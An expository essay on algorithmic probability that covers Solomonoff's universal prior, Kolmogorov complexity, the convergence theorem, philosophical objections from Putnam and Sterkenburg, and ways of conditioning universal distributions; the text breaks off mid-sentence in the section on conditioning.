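# Solomonoff's universal prior, search guided by conditional universal distributions, and AIXI

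## Background: programs, complexity and universal machines

Algorithmic probability is a theory of inference in which the probability of a piece of data depends on the lengths of the computer programs that produce it. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1960. The theory applies both to predicting how a sequence continues and to deciding which candidate solution to try first when a problem has an enormous number of them.

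A probability over programs helps with both prediction and search. To predict the next symbol, we can combine the predictions of every program that reproduces the data so far, giving more weight to the more probable programs. To search for a solution, we can write each candidate as a program and give the more probable ones more of the available time. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a memoir of her husband, Grace Solomonoff (2026) explains that an algorithm may work on some problems and fail on others, and that when one fails, good probabilities for the rest indicate where to look next. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, addresses a third problem, how to choose actions when they affect the data the agent later receives.

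### Universal machines and halting

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited memory tape. An ordinary Turing machine performs one fixed task, but a universal machine reads a description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, and does what that machine would have done. A Python interpreter with unlimited memory is universal, because a programmer can write a simulator of any Turing machine in Python. Program lengths depend on which universal machine the programs run on, so the theorist chooses one in advance as the reference machine.

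The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. For example, a program could check the even numbers above two in order and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a general test for halting would settle the conjecture.

Turing proved that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. If someone had such a test, they could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the test predicts a halt and halting if it predicts a loop. The test would be wrong about that program. Running a program can show that it halts, but a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. Most of the uncomputability in this subject results from this asymmetry.

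### Why a program of n bits gets weight 2^-n

If the reference machine reads fair coin flips as its program, the chance that the first $n$ flips spell out a particular $n$-bit program is $2^{-n}$. Solomonoff derived his weights this way in his 2003 lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and a 20-bit program has weight of about one in a million. Given the machine and the coin flips, the preference for short programs follows without a separate assumption about simplicity.

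However, if every string of bits counts as a program, the weights add up to infinity. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, each with weight $2^{-n}$, so each length contributes a total of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes Solomonoff's ad hoc fix in 1960, which was to multiply each weight by an extra factor slightly below one for every symbol in the program.

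The cleaner fix is to require the set of valid programs to be prefix-free, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Telephone numbers work this way so that the exchange can detect when the caller has finished dialling. The programs 0, 10 and 110 form a prefix-free set, but adding 01 would make it no longer prefix-free, because 01 begins with 0.

To see why the weights now behave, picture all infinite sequences of coin flips. Those that begin with a program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ make up a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the whole. Could one sequence begin with two different programs? Then the shorter program would be the beginning of the longer, which the rule forbids. The shares therefore never overlap, and

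$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1.$$

This is the Kraft inequality. For the set 0, 10, 110, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. The remaining 1/8 corresponds to sequences that start with 111, on which the machine never reads a complete program.

A program then has to mark its own end, but this adds little to its length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start with a crude method that puts $n$ ones and a zero in front of an $n$-bit string, so that a reader knows how many bits to expect. This roughly doubles the length. Applying the same method only to the number $n$, written in binary, and then appending the string unchanged gives a total of about $n + 2\log_2 n + 1$ bits. A string of a million bits needs roughly forty extra.

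### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short program can print "1" in a loop, and specifying the number 10,000 takes only about 14 bits. The first million binary digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity.

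Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short descriptions. Fewer than $2^m$ descriptions are shorter than $m$ bits, and each describes at most one string. Among strings of length $n$, the fraction with complexity below $n-k$ is therefore less than $2^{-k}$. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

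Many programs may print the same $x$, and the shortest has the largest coin-flip weight, $2^{-K(x)}$. This weight is a first approximation to the total weight of all the programs for $x$.

No program computes $K$. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a version of the old paradox about "the least number that nobody can describe in under twenty words". If a program for $K$ existed, a second program could use it to find and print the first number with complexity at least $m$. This second program would consist of a fixed text of $c$ bits plus the number $m$, which takes about $2\log_2 m$ bits. For $m$ equal to a million, a program of about $c + 40$ bits would print a number whose shortest program has at least a million bits. Since $c$ doesn't depend on $m$, a large enough $m$ makes the second program shorter than $m$ bits, which contradicts the complexity of the number it prints.

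It is easy to get an upper bound on a file's complexity, though, by compressing the file with a program such as gzip and adding the length of the decompressor to the length of the result. If gzip shrinks the file a lot, the file is simple, but if it doesn't, a much shorter program that produces the file may still exist.

### Changing the machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Solomonoff noticed this problem early. After reading Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, he began to think about how much data one can pack into a given number of bits. In a recollection that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he complained that one could pack any string into one bit by choosing a suitable definition. For example, one could build a machine that prints the complete works of Shakespeare when given the program "0".

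The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines with complexities $K_1$ and $K_2$ there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for $x$. The result is a LISP program for $x$ that is longer than the Java program by the length of the compiler. So the LISP complexity of $x$ exceeds its Java complexity by at most that length, whatever $x$ is. Swapping the two languages gives the bound in the other direction.

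The theorem covers the Shakespeare machine too. A one-bit program does produce the plays on that machine, but a LISP simulator of the machine has to include the plays, so $C$ is about as large as the LISP complexity of Shakespeare. The theorem allows a constant this large but rules out a discrepancy that keeps growing with the data.

If the compiler takes 100,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a gigabyte of data but outweighs everything else for a string of twenty bits. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that a claim about the complexity of one particular short string is therefore not very meaningful, and that the theory is about what happens as strings get longer. The constant also looks larger once lengths become weights, because $C$ extra bits in a program's length divide its probability by $2^C$.

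### Missing probability, and approximation from below

An ordinary probability measure on sequences loses nothing as the sequence grows: the probability of a beginning $x$ equals the probability of $x$ followed by 0 plus that of $x$ followed by 1. Random programs break this rule. Some of them print $x$ and then compute forever without printing another symbol, and their share of the probability goes to neither continuation. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for the leak. It requires only

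$$\mu(x) \ge \mu(x0) + \mu(x1),$$

with a total of at most one. Take a machine that prints an endless row of ones if the first flip is heads and prints nothing if it is tails. Sequences that start with 1 have probability one half, sequences that start with 0 have none, and the other half is gone.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a series of approximations that never decrease and that converge to it from below. There need not be a computable bound on the remaining error. The standard example is the halting probability Ω, the probability that the reference machine halts when its program is generated by coin flips. If we run all programs side by side, a few steps each in turn, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ halts, the total converges to Ω from below.

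There is no general way to tell how far the total still is from Ω. If we knew it was within less than $2^{-n}$ of Ω, we would know that no program of $n$ bits or fewer that was still running could ever halt, because its weight alone would push the total past Ω. That would solve the halting problem for every program up to that length. In his 2003 lecture, Solomonoff compared approximating his distribution with approximating √2. Neither has a finite decimal expansion, but each approximation to √2 has a known limit on its error, while approximations to his distribution have no useful one.

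### Bayes' rule

Probabilities over programs have to change as data arrives, and Bayes' rule is the recipe. Start with a weight $w(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$. When data $x$ comes in, multiply each weight by the likelihood, the probability that $h$ gave to $x$, and rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$w(h \mid x) = \frac{w(h)\,P(x \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} w(h')\,P(x \mid h')}.$$

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. "A fair coin" has a 3-bit program and weight 1/8, and "always 1" has a 5-bit program and weight 1/32. Each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the likelihood it assigns to the observed bits. After two ones in a row, the likelihoods are 1/4 and 1, so both products equal 1/32. After ten ones, the coin's product is 1/8 × 1/1024, and the product for "always 1" is 256 times larger. The forecast for the next symbol is the weighted average of the two hypotheses'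 predictions, which now gives another one a probability of about 0.998. If a hypothesis is a deterministic program, its likelihood is either 1 or 0, so a single wrong symbol eliminates it, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

The rule does not determine the starting weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the established view among Bayesians that these weights express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely and that will suit some circumstances but not others. On that view, there can be no universal prior. Solomonoff nevertheless proposed one, with weights based on program length.

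### From Dartmouth to Whistler

The two questions came up together at the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested that every mathematical problem takes the form "here is a machine and a desired output, find the input". Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues did not fit this form. According to Gács and Vitányi, McCarthy then suggested that if a machine printed the known part of a sequence and kept going, its further output might be a reasonable extrapolation. The conversation got no further. In hindsight, the two men had a good part of the theory and mainly lacked a way to choose among all the machines that print the known part.

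Solomonoff had attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's lectures at Chicago and wanted to replace Carnap's account of inductive reasoning with a completely general one. He published the first version in February 1960 as a Zator Company technical report and revised it that November. He first weighted a sequence by its shortest description alone, then argued that every other description should also carry some weight. The full paper came out in two parts in 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) set out four models of induction. He thought they were likely but not certain to be equivalent, and conceded that he had few rigorous results.

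Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who had axiomatized probability, published his definition of complexity in 1965. He had reached it independently of Solomonoff, out of an interest in information and randomness. Gregory Chaitin arrived at the same notion a little later. The quantity is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff came up with it first and treated it as a by-product. Few people read Solomonoff until Kolmogorov began to cite him in 1968. Solomonoff was puzzled that Kolmogorov, of all people, had not applied the idea to induction. Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, suggested to Solomonoff that induction had not yet been a mathematical problem.

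Around 1970 Levin gave the universal prior the rigorous form that later authors use, and in 1973 he announced, without proof, a search method that gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability. Solomonoff, who got to know Levin in Boston in 1978, probably wrote down the first proof. By 1986 Solomonoff had combined prediction and search in a single paper. According to his summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the paper covers algorithmic probability first and then its use for near-optimal search. In 2000 Hutter's AIXI combined Solomonoff's prediction with decision theory.

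On Saturday 14 December 2002, researchers from all three programmes spoke at a workshop in Whistler, British Columbia, part of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, both of the Swiss institute IDSIA, had organised the workshop. According to the timetable of NIPS's *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search* (2002), Solomonoff spoke at 7.45 about a machine that learns to solve harder problems by working through easier ones. Schmidhuber followed at 9.15 with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a program search that reuses its earlier solutions, and Hutter presented AIXI at 17.45.

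The organisers of the NIPS workshop had promised a lively discussion between optimists, who thought the future belonged to universal or nearly universal learners, and pessimists, who did not. Ilya Nemenman, of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, was among the pessimists. He argued in his abstract that whenever learning succeeds, it is because somebody has already put a non-universal measure on the space of solutions, perhaps without noticing.

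## How the universal prior predicts

McCarthy's suggestion at Dartmouth did not specify which of the many machines that print the known part of a sequence we should use to predict the next symbol. The universal prior $M$ combines the predictions of all of them, giving each a weight.

### Two ways to write M

The reference machine has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. It reads the input and writes the output in one direction only, so it cannot change a symbol it has printed, but it can move back and forth on the work tape. When the input is a sequence of coin flips, $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$, regardless of what the machine prints after $x$ or whether it halts.

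To turn this into a sum over programs, we have to avoid counting the same coin flips twice. If the machine has printed $x$ by the time it has read 0110, it has also printed $x$ on the longer inputs 01100 and 01101. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, therefore counts only the minimal programs for $x$, those whose output no longer begins with $x$ if we remove their last bit:

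$$M(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{minimal for}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

No minimal program is the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality the sum can't exceed one.

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) distinguish two kinds of program in the sum. Some determine their output completely, like a program that prints 01 over and over. Others are samplers, which begin with the code for a probabilistic model and use the rest of the input as random bits to draw data from that model. A sampler for a fair coin is very short because, after a brief preamble, it only copies its input to its output.

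If we group the programs by the model $\nu$ they start with, each group contributes the weight of the model's description times the probability that the model gives to $x$. So $M$ is also a weighted average of models:

$$M(x)\approx\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where the two sides agree up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on $x$. The sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, including the leaky ones that may stop predicting. It would be tidier to average over computable measures without leaks, but no program can list exactly those. It would have to tell which machines go on printing forever, and the halting problem rules that out. A program can list all machines, so the leaky ones come along.

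Now keep a single model $\mu$ from the average and drop all the others. What remains can't be larger than the whole, so for every string $x$

$$M(x)\ge 2^{-k}\mu(x),$$

where $k$ is the length in bits of the description of $\mu$ on the reference machine. This is dominance. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call it the key to the strong convergence results, and it does nearly all the work in what follows.

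### A forecast with two hypotheses

The forecast that the next bit is 1, after $x$, is

$$M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

In terms of coin flips, this is the share of the weight behind $x$ that belongs to programs which print a 1 next.

We can't calculate $M$, but we can follow the arithmetic with only two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is "repeat 01" and has weight $2^{-5}$. Hypothesis B is a fair coin and has weight $2^{-2}$. Suppose that we have seen 010101. A gave this string probability 1, so its product is 1/32. B gave it probability 1/64, so its product is 1/4 × 1/64 = 1/256. The mixture's value for 010101 is the sum, 9/256. For 0101010 the two products are 1/32 and 1/512, which add up to 17/512. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore

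$$\frac{17/512}{9/256}=\frac{17}{18}.$$

Before any data came in, B was eight times as probable as A. Each bit that fits the pattern doubles A's odds against B, so they are equally probable after three bits, and after six, A is eight times as probable as B. If the next bit were 1, A would be ruled out and the forecast would go back to one half.

This example has only two hypotheses, whereas $M$ includes every program that has printed 010101 so far. One of them prints 01 three times and then only ones. Giving that program a weight of $2^{-12}$ lowers the predicted probability of 0 from 0.944 to 0.938. $M$ contains infinitely many programs that lower this probability, mostly with tiny weights, and for many of them nobody can tell whether they will ever print another symbol.

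One could also predict with the best hypothesis alone. Minimum description length, a widely used method of statistical inference, does roughly this, and in the example it would predict 0 with certainty. Solomonoff says that the two approaches give nearly the same predictions when one hypothesis has much more weight than the others, but that using only the best one gives overconfident predictions when several have about the same weight.

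### Normalising

Both toy hypotheses always predict something, so their forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to one. With $M$ they add up to less, because some programs print $x$ and then fall silent. Suppose the forecasts are 0.6 for 0 and 0.2 for 1, with the missing 0.2 belonging to silent programs. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, shares out the missing part in proportion, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 here. In general, the normalised prior $M'$ starts at 1 for the empty string and satisfies

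$$M'(x1)=M'(x)\,\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

with the corresponding rule for 0. The odds between the two symbols stay the same. Solomonoff chose this rule over other ways of normalising because it makes $M'(x)$ as large as possible compared with $M(x)$, which gives the tightest bound on the prediction error.

Normalising has a price, though: $M$ is lower semicomputable and $M'$ isn't.

### Why the forecasts converge

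Suppose that some computable source $\mu$ generates the sequence, and that we compare its own probability for each bit with the probability that the universal prior gives. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which he published in 1978, bounds the expected total of the squared differences:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M'(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\tfrac12\,k\ln 2\approx0.35\,k.$$

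Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before bit $t$, and $k$ is again the number of bits needed to describe the source. The bound doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

The reason is easiest to see when the source is deterministic. The value of $M$ on the first $n$ symbols is at most the product of its forecasts for the symbols that occurred. By dominance, this product never falls below $2^{-k}$. Each time $M$ gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, the product shrinks by at least half, so this can happen at most $k$ times. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses the same fact to show that the forecasts for the correct symbol converge to 1. The product never increases and stays above a positive bound, so it converges to a positive limit, and its factors must approach 1.

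For a random source we need an average in place of this count. The relative entropy between $\mu$ and $M'$ over the first $n$ bits is

$$D_n=\mathbf{E}_\mu\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M'(x_{1:n})}\right].$$

Normalising never lowers the value of a string, so the dominance bound also holds for $M'$. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most $2^k$ on every string, which gives $D_n\le k\ln 2$ for every $n$. Both probabilities are products of forecasts for single bits, and the logarithm turns these products into sums, so $D_n$ equals the expected sum of the relative entropies between the two forecasts at each step. By Pinsker's inequality, each relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Twice the expected total squared difference is therefore at most $k\ln 2$, and dividing by two gives the theorem.

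In the toy example, where the true source is "repeat 01" and $k=5$, the bound is 1.73, and the actual squared errors add up to about 0.57. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347, so the expected number of steps where the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, even if the sequence runs to billions of steps.

Hutter extends the result to decisions. Suppose that each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the outcome. Then the square root of the total expected loss from acting on the mixture $M$ exceeds the square root of the best achievable expected loss by at most $\sqrt{2k\ln2}$. With $k=1{,}000$, if someone who knew the source would have a total expected loss of one million, the expected loss of someone using $M$ would be at most about 7.6 percent higher.

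### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds the total squared error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff concludes that the squared error must fall faster than $1/n$, but strictly, the bound still allows occasional large errors at increasingly rare times. Hutter calls the bounds for individual time steps weak.

The size of $k$ matters more in practice. A source might begin by reading out a stored table of a million random bits. Its description has to contain the table, so $k$ is about a million and the bound is about 347,000. A forecaster who gave every bit in the table a probability of one half would have a total squared error of 250,000, which is within the bound. The theorem is therefore compatible with $M$ learning nothing useful for the first million bits. The value of $k$ also depends on the reference machine, and a badly chosen machine can make it enormous even for a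 source that looks simple to us.

The source must also be computable, and nobody knows whether natural sources always are. Part of the result holds without this assumption. Suppose we measure a predictor's loss on each bit as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Taking logarithms of both sides of the dominance inequality then shows that, on every sequence, $M$'s total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most $k$ bits, where $k$ is now the description length of the predictor. Sterkenburg's thesis, *Universal Prediction* (2018), separates these two claims. A method is universally reliable if it does well whatever the source, and universally optimal if it does about as well as any other method whatever the data. The second claim assumes nothing about how the world produces data. It does restrict the competitors to computable methods,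 which seems a fair restriction on predictors.

The bound in terms of $k$ can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a coin has a bias whose digits follow no rule. No finite program describes this source exactly, so there is no $k$ to put in the bound. But the later digits barely affect forecasts. Troiani and Murfet build a single sampler for any reasonably well-behaved statistical model with continuous parameters. The sampler picks a region of the parameter space at random, gradually narrows it, and draws each piece of data using the centre of the current region. The probability it assigns to any data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of what Bayesian statistics gives for the whole model. Because $M$ dominates the sampler, the probability $M$ assigns is also at least a fixed fraction of the Bayesian one.

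For a coin whose bias isn't too close to 0 or 1, encoding $n$ tosses with $M$ takes at most a constant plus about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ more bits than encoding them with the best bias known from the start. For a million tosses, the second term is about ten bits. As tosses accumulate, the weight concentrates on a shrinking range of biases around the right one, and $M$ never has to find that bias exactly.

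### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

No computable predictor can do as well as $M$. For any such predictor, Solomonoff constructs a sequence that it predicts badly. Each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor's error is then at least one half at every step, so its total squared error grows without bound, by at least a quarter per bit.

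Laplace's rule is one predictor that this procedure defeats. The rule estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. Its first estimate is 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The next estimate is 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The third is 1/2 again, so the third bit is 0, and the fourth is 2/5, so the fourth bit is 1. The resulting sequence is 010101..., which the toy mixture learned in half a dozen bits. But the toy mixture is also computable, so the same procedure works against it. The procedure produces 1000..., whose first bit rules out hypothesis A, and the mixture then gives every later bit a probability of one half.

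If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence that defeats it, because we can run the procedure. We can use this to prove that $M$'s forecasts are not computable. If they were, the sequence that defeats them would have a finite description length $k$, and the convergence theorem would cap the total squared error at $0.35k$. But the error on that sequence is at least a quarter per bit, so the total grows without limit and eventually exceeds the cap, which is a contradiction.

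Solomonoff calls an induction method complete if it finds any describable regularity in the data. In his view, no complete method can be computable. He called incomputability a desirable feature that does no harm in practice. He compared approximating $M$ to the travelling salesman problem, in which we look for the shortest route through many cities. We can always tell which of two routes is shorter, and we use good routes even though we usually can't tell how much longer they are than the shortest one.

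The comparison with the travelling salesman is fair for $M(x)$ itself, where the larger of two approximations from below is always the better one. A forecast, however, is the ratio of two such values. As we run more programs, the numerator and denominator both grow, and the ratio can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), classify the forecast as limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it. We can stop the program at any time and take the current guess, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. Unlike a salesman comparing the lengths of two routes, we can't tell which guess is better.

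### Putnam's argument, extended

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a construction like Solomonoff's in 1963 to argue against Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam required a universal method of induction to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, and the construction shows that no method can meet both requirements.

Sterkenburg reads the theory of $M$ as an attempt to avoid Putnam's argument by relaxing its second demand from computability to lower semicomputability. $M$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and dominates all others, but its forecasts are not lower semicomputable, as Leike and Hutter first showed. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof.

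The forecasts of $M$ cannot be approximated from below. If they could be, we could compute the following sequence. We check longer and longer rows of ones, improving the approximations as we go, until we find a row after which the forecast for another 1 exceeds one half. Such a row exists because the forecast approaches 1 along the sequence 111.... We put a 0 after that row, add ones until the forecast again exceeds one half, put in another 0, and so on. Because this sequence is computable, the probability $M$ gives to each next symbol should approach 1. But $M$ gives every 0 a probability below one half, and there are infinitely many zeros, which is a contradiction.

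Relaxing the demand further, so that forecasts need only be limit computable, doesn't help. Putnam's original construction works again when given the answers to the halting problem, and the same happens at every higher level of incomputability. In practice, a forecaster also has to stop approximating at some point and announce a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and some sequence defeats it. Otherwise, it is hard to see how anyone could carry out the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

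I think he is right about methods that somebody could carry out. Solomonoff accepted the same mathematics, so they disagree about whether a method that nobody can carry out is still worth having as an ideal.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. $M$ gives shorter programs more weight and also predicts well. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) denies that these facts show that preferring simplicity leads to good predictions, and his 2026 chapter argues the point further.

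The proof of convergence uses dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. If we cut the weight of A ("repeat 01") in the toy example from $2^{-5}$ to $2^{-100}$, the mixture still learns the pattern, but A needs 98 bits to match the coin's weight instead of three. Shorter programs get a better bound, but which programs are short depends on the language we chose.

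Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, by deriving the weights from indifference between the possible values of each bit of a code. If the first bit separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates apples from oranges, a carrot gets probability 1/2 and an apple 1/4. If each item instead has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, each gets 1/3. More generally, any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which more probable items have shorter names, so every predictor favours simplicity in some language.

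Sterkenburg similarly objects to using $M$ as the "gold standard" for machine learning, as Solomonoff proposed. For any computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and a limit on computing time under which that predictor counts as an approximation to $M$. Calling a system an approximation to $M$ therefore gives no information about it. The advice to approximate $M$ amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and any approximation we build loses the guarantee that made $M$ attractive. His example is a study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that certain neural networks with random parameters favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg finds this interesting as a fact about those networks, and would ask for which data their preference is appropriate.

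Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the best reply I know of in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They concede that simplicity depends on the language and that data alone can't supply a preference among hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we know only that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that fit, equal numbers give each possible value at 0. Past experience with other functions doesn't break the tie, because guessing the next function from earlier ones is a problem of the same kind.

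They defend accessibility instead of simplicity. A predictor is accessible if a short string is enough to point to it, given everything we already have. For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes a long string to spell out, but a short command can retrieve it if the computer is online. They therefore measure program lengths on a universal machine that has access to all the information we already have. They prove that the resulting version of $M$ can do worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains additional information about the data. A predictor with next year's sports results in its code would beat this version of $M$ at predicting them, but that is hardly an objection to it.

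This answers part of Sterkenburg's case. It gives a reason for the preference that doesn't rely on an absolute notion of simplicity, and a reason to choose a version of $M$ that starts from what we already know. It also improves on the earlier bound, which included the full length of a rival predictor even if most of its code was freely available.

It gives much weaker support to the claim about machine learning. Ebtekar and colleagues think that current AI systems roughly approximate their ideal, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and agree that the ideal is incomputable. The diagonal argument also still applies when a predictor has access to more information, because the construction can use the same information. So a designer who accepts their account knows what to aim for in the limit of infinite computing power, but has no guarantee about any program that can actually run.

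## What it means to condition the universal prior

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland measure program lengths on a machine that has access to everything we already know. There are at least four ways to give a universal distribution access to side information, and they don't give the same probabilities. In some, a program has to reproduce the side information before it gets any weight, while in others it can read the information without having to encode it.

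### Continuing a sequence

Forecasting uses the simplest kind of conditioning. If the output so far is $x$, the probability that it continues with the string $y$ is

$$M(y\mid x)=\frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}.$$

This extends the forecast for a single bit to a string of any length, because the forecasts for successive bits multiply. Only programs that print $x$ contribute, which suits prediction because we want to learn about whatever produced the data.

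Conditioning on a prefix suits problem solving less well. Let $x$ be the text "Find the factors of 8,633" and let $y$ be a proposed answer. $M(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a text beginning with $x$ continues with $y$, but in an exercise book the next line might well be another exercise. A program with a good factoring method also gets no weight unless it first prints the question. So $M(y\mid x)$ depends on how people write exercises as well as on how to factor numbers.

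### A distribution over finished objects

A solution is a finished object, such as a program or a pair of factors, whereas $M(x)$ covers every output that begins with $x$. The discrete universal distribution counts only outputs that are exactly $x$. It uses a prefix machine $U$, one whose valid programs form a prefix-free set:

$$m(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

A string of $n$ zeros illustrates the difference between $M$ and $m$. However large $n$ is, $M$ gives the string at least the weight of the program that prints zeros forever. A program that counts towards $m$ has to stop after exactly $n$ zeros, so it has to encode $n$. For a typical $n$ of about a million, this takes about twenty bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

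Levin's coding theorem links $m$ to Kolmogorov complexity:

$$-\log_2 m(x)=K(x)+O(1).$$

Here $O(1)$ stands for an error of at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every $x$. Half of the theorem is immediate, because the shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum. The more surprising half is that all the longer programs for $x$ together contribute at most a constant times as much as the shortest one.

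Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, concludes from this that an object with many long descriptions must also have a shorter one. If 1,024 programs of 100 bits each print $x$, their combined weight is $2^{10}\times2^{-100}=2^{-90}$, so $x$ must have a program of 90 bits, up to the constant.

### Dividing a joint distribution

Probability textbooks define the conditional probability of $x$ given $y$ as the probability of both divided by the probability of $y$. We can do the same here. Let $m(x,y)$ be the probability that the prefix machine outputs the pair $x,y$, and define

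$$r(x\mid y)=\frac{m(x,y)}{\sum_z m(z,y)}.$$

The natural comparison for $-\log_2 r(x\mid y)$ is $K(x\mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when the machine can read $y$ on an auxiliary tape. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) shows that the difference between the two is not bounded by a constant.

To see why, we can use the plain coding theorem to turn both parts of the fraction into program lengths. Up to a constant, $-\log_2 r(x\mid y)$ is $K(x,y)-K(y)$, the number of extra bits needed to describe the pair once we have paid for $y$. Symmetry of information, which Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes as the analogue of the chain rule for conditional probabilities, gives this number:

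$$K(x,y)=K(y)+K(x\mid y,K(y))+O(1).$$

The last term conditions on $K(y)$ as well as $y$ because a program for the pair can start with the shortest program for $y$. The machine gets $y$ by running that program and $K(y)$ by measuring its length.

The ratio therefore behaves as if $K(y)$ were given along with $y$, although no program can compute $K(y)$ from $y$. For a string $y$ of $n$ bits, $K(y)$ is at most slightly more than $n$, so writing it down takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits plus a smaller overhead. But Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) show that for some strings of every length, describing $K(y)$ takes nearly that many bits even when $y$ is given.

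For such a string, let $x$ be the number $K(y)$. The ratio gives this $x$ at least a fixed positive probability, however long $y$ is, whereas a program that can read only $y$ needs nearly $\log_2 n$ bits to print $x$. If $y$ has a million bits, the gap is about twenty bits, or a factor of about a million in probability.

Vitányi states his theorem with a much larger error term, proportional to the length of $y$, and adds that this can't be improved in general. His proof gives a term proportional to the logarithm of the length, and the proof is right, because the discrepancy can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe $K(y)$. For the million-bit string, this reduces the term from something on the order of a million bits to about twenty. His conclusion still holds, since a logarithm also grows beyond any constant.

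Vitányi also considers conditioning on the fact that $x$ belongs to a finite set $B$. The textbook definition divides $m(x)$ by the total weight of $B$ and gives every string outside $B$ probability zero. A program can print such a string whatever is on its tape, so no coding theorem can hold for this definition. His further argument, about strings inside $B$, doesn't work as written. He replaces the total weight of $B$ with the weight of a single string that encodes $B$, which gives probabilities above one.

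A small example shows that the recipe fails inside the set. Let $B$ contain a row of 100 zeros and a string of 100 coin flips. Dividing by the total removes the possibilities outside $B$ but leaves the odds between these two strings unchanged, at about $2^{100}$ to one in favour of the zeros. If we instead put the list of both strings on an auxiliary tape that programs can read, "print the first entry" and "print the second entry" are about equally short programs, so the odds become roughly even.

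### Putting the problem on a tape

For a problem solver the tape is usually the better choice. We write the problem $y$ on it and define

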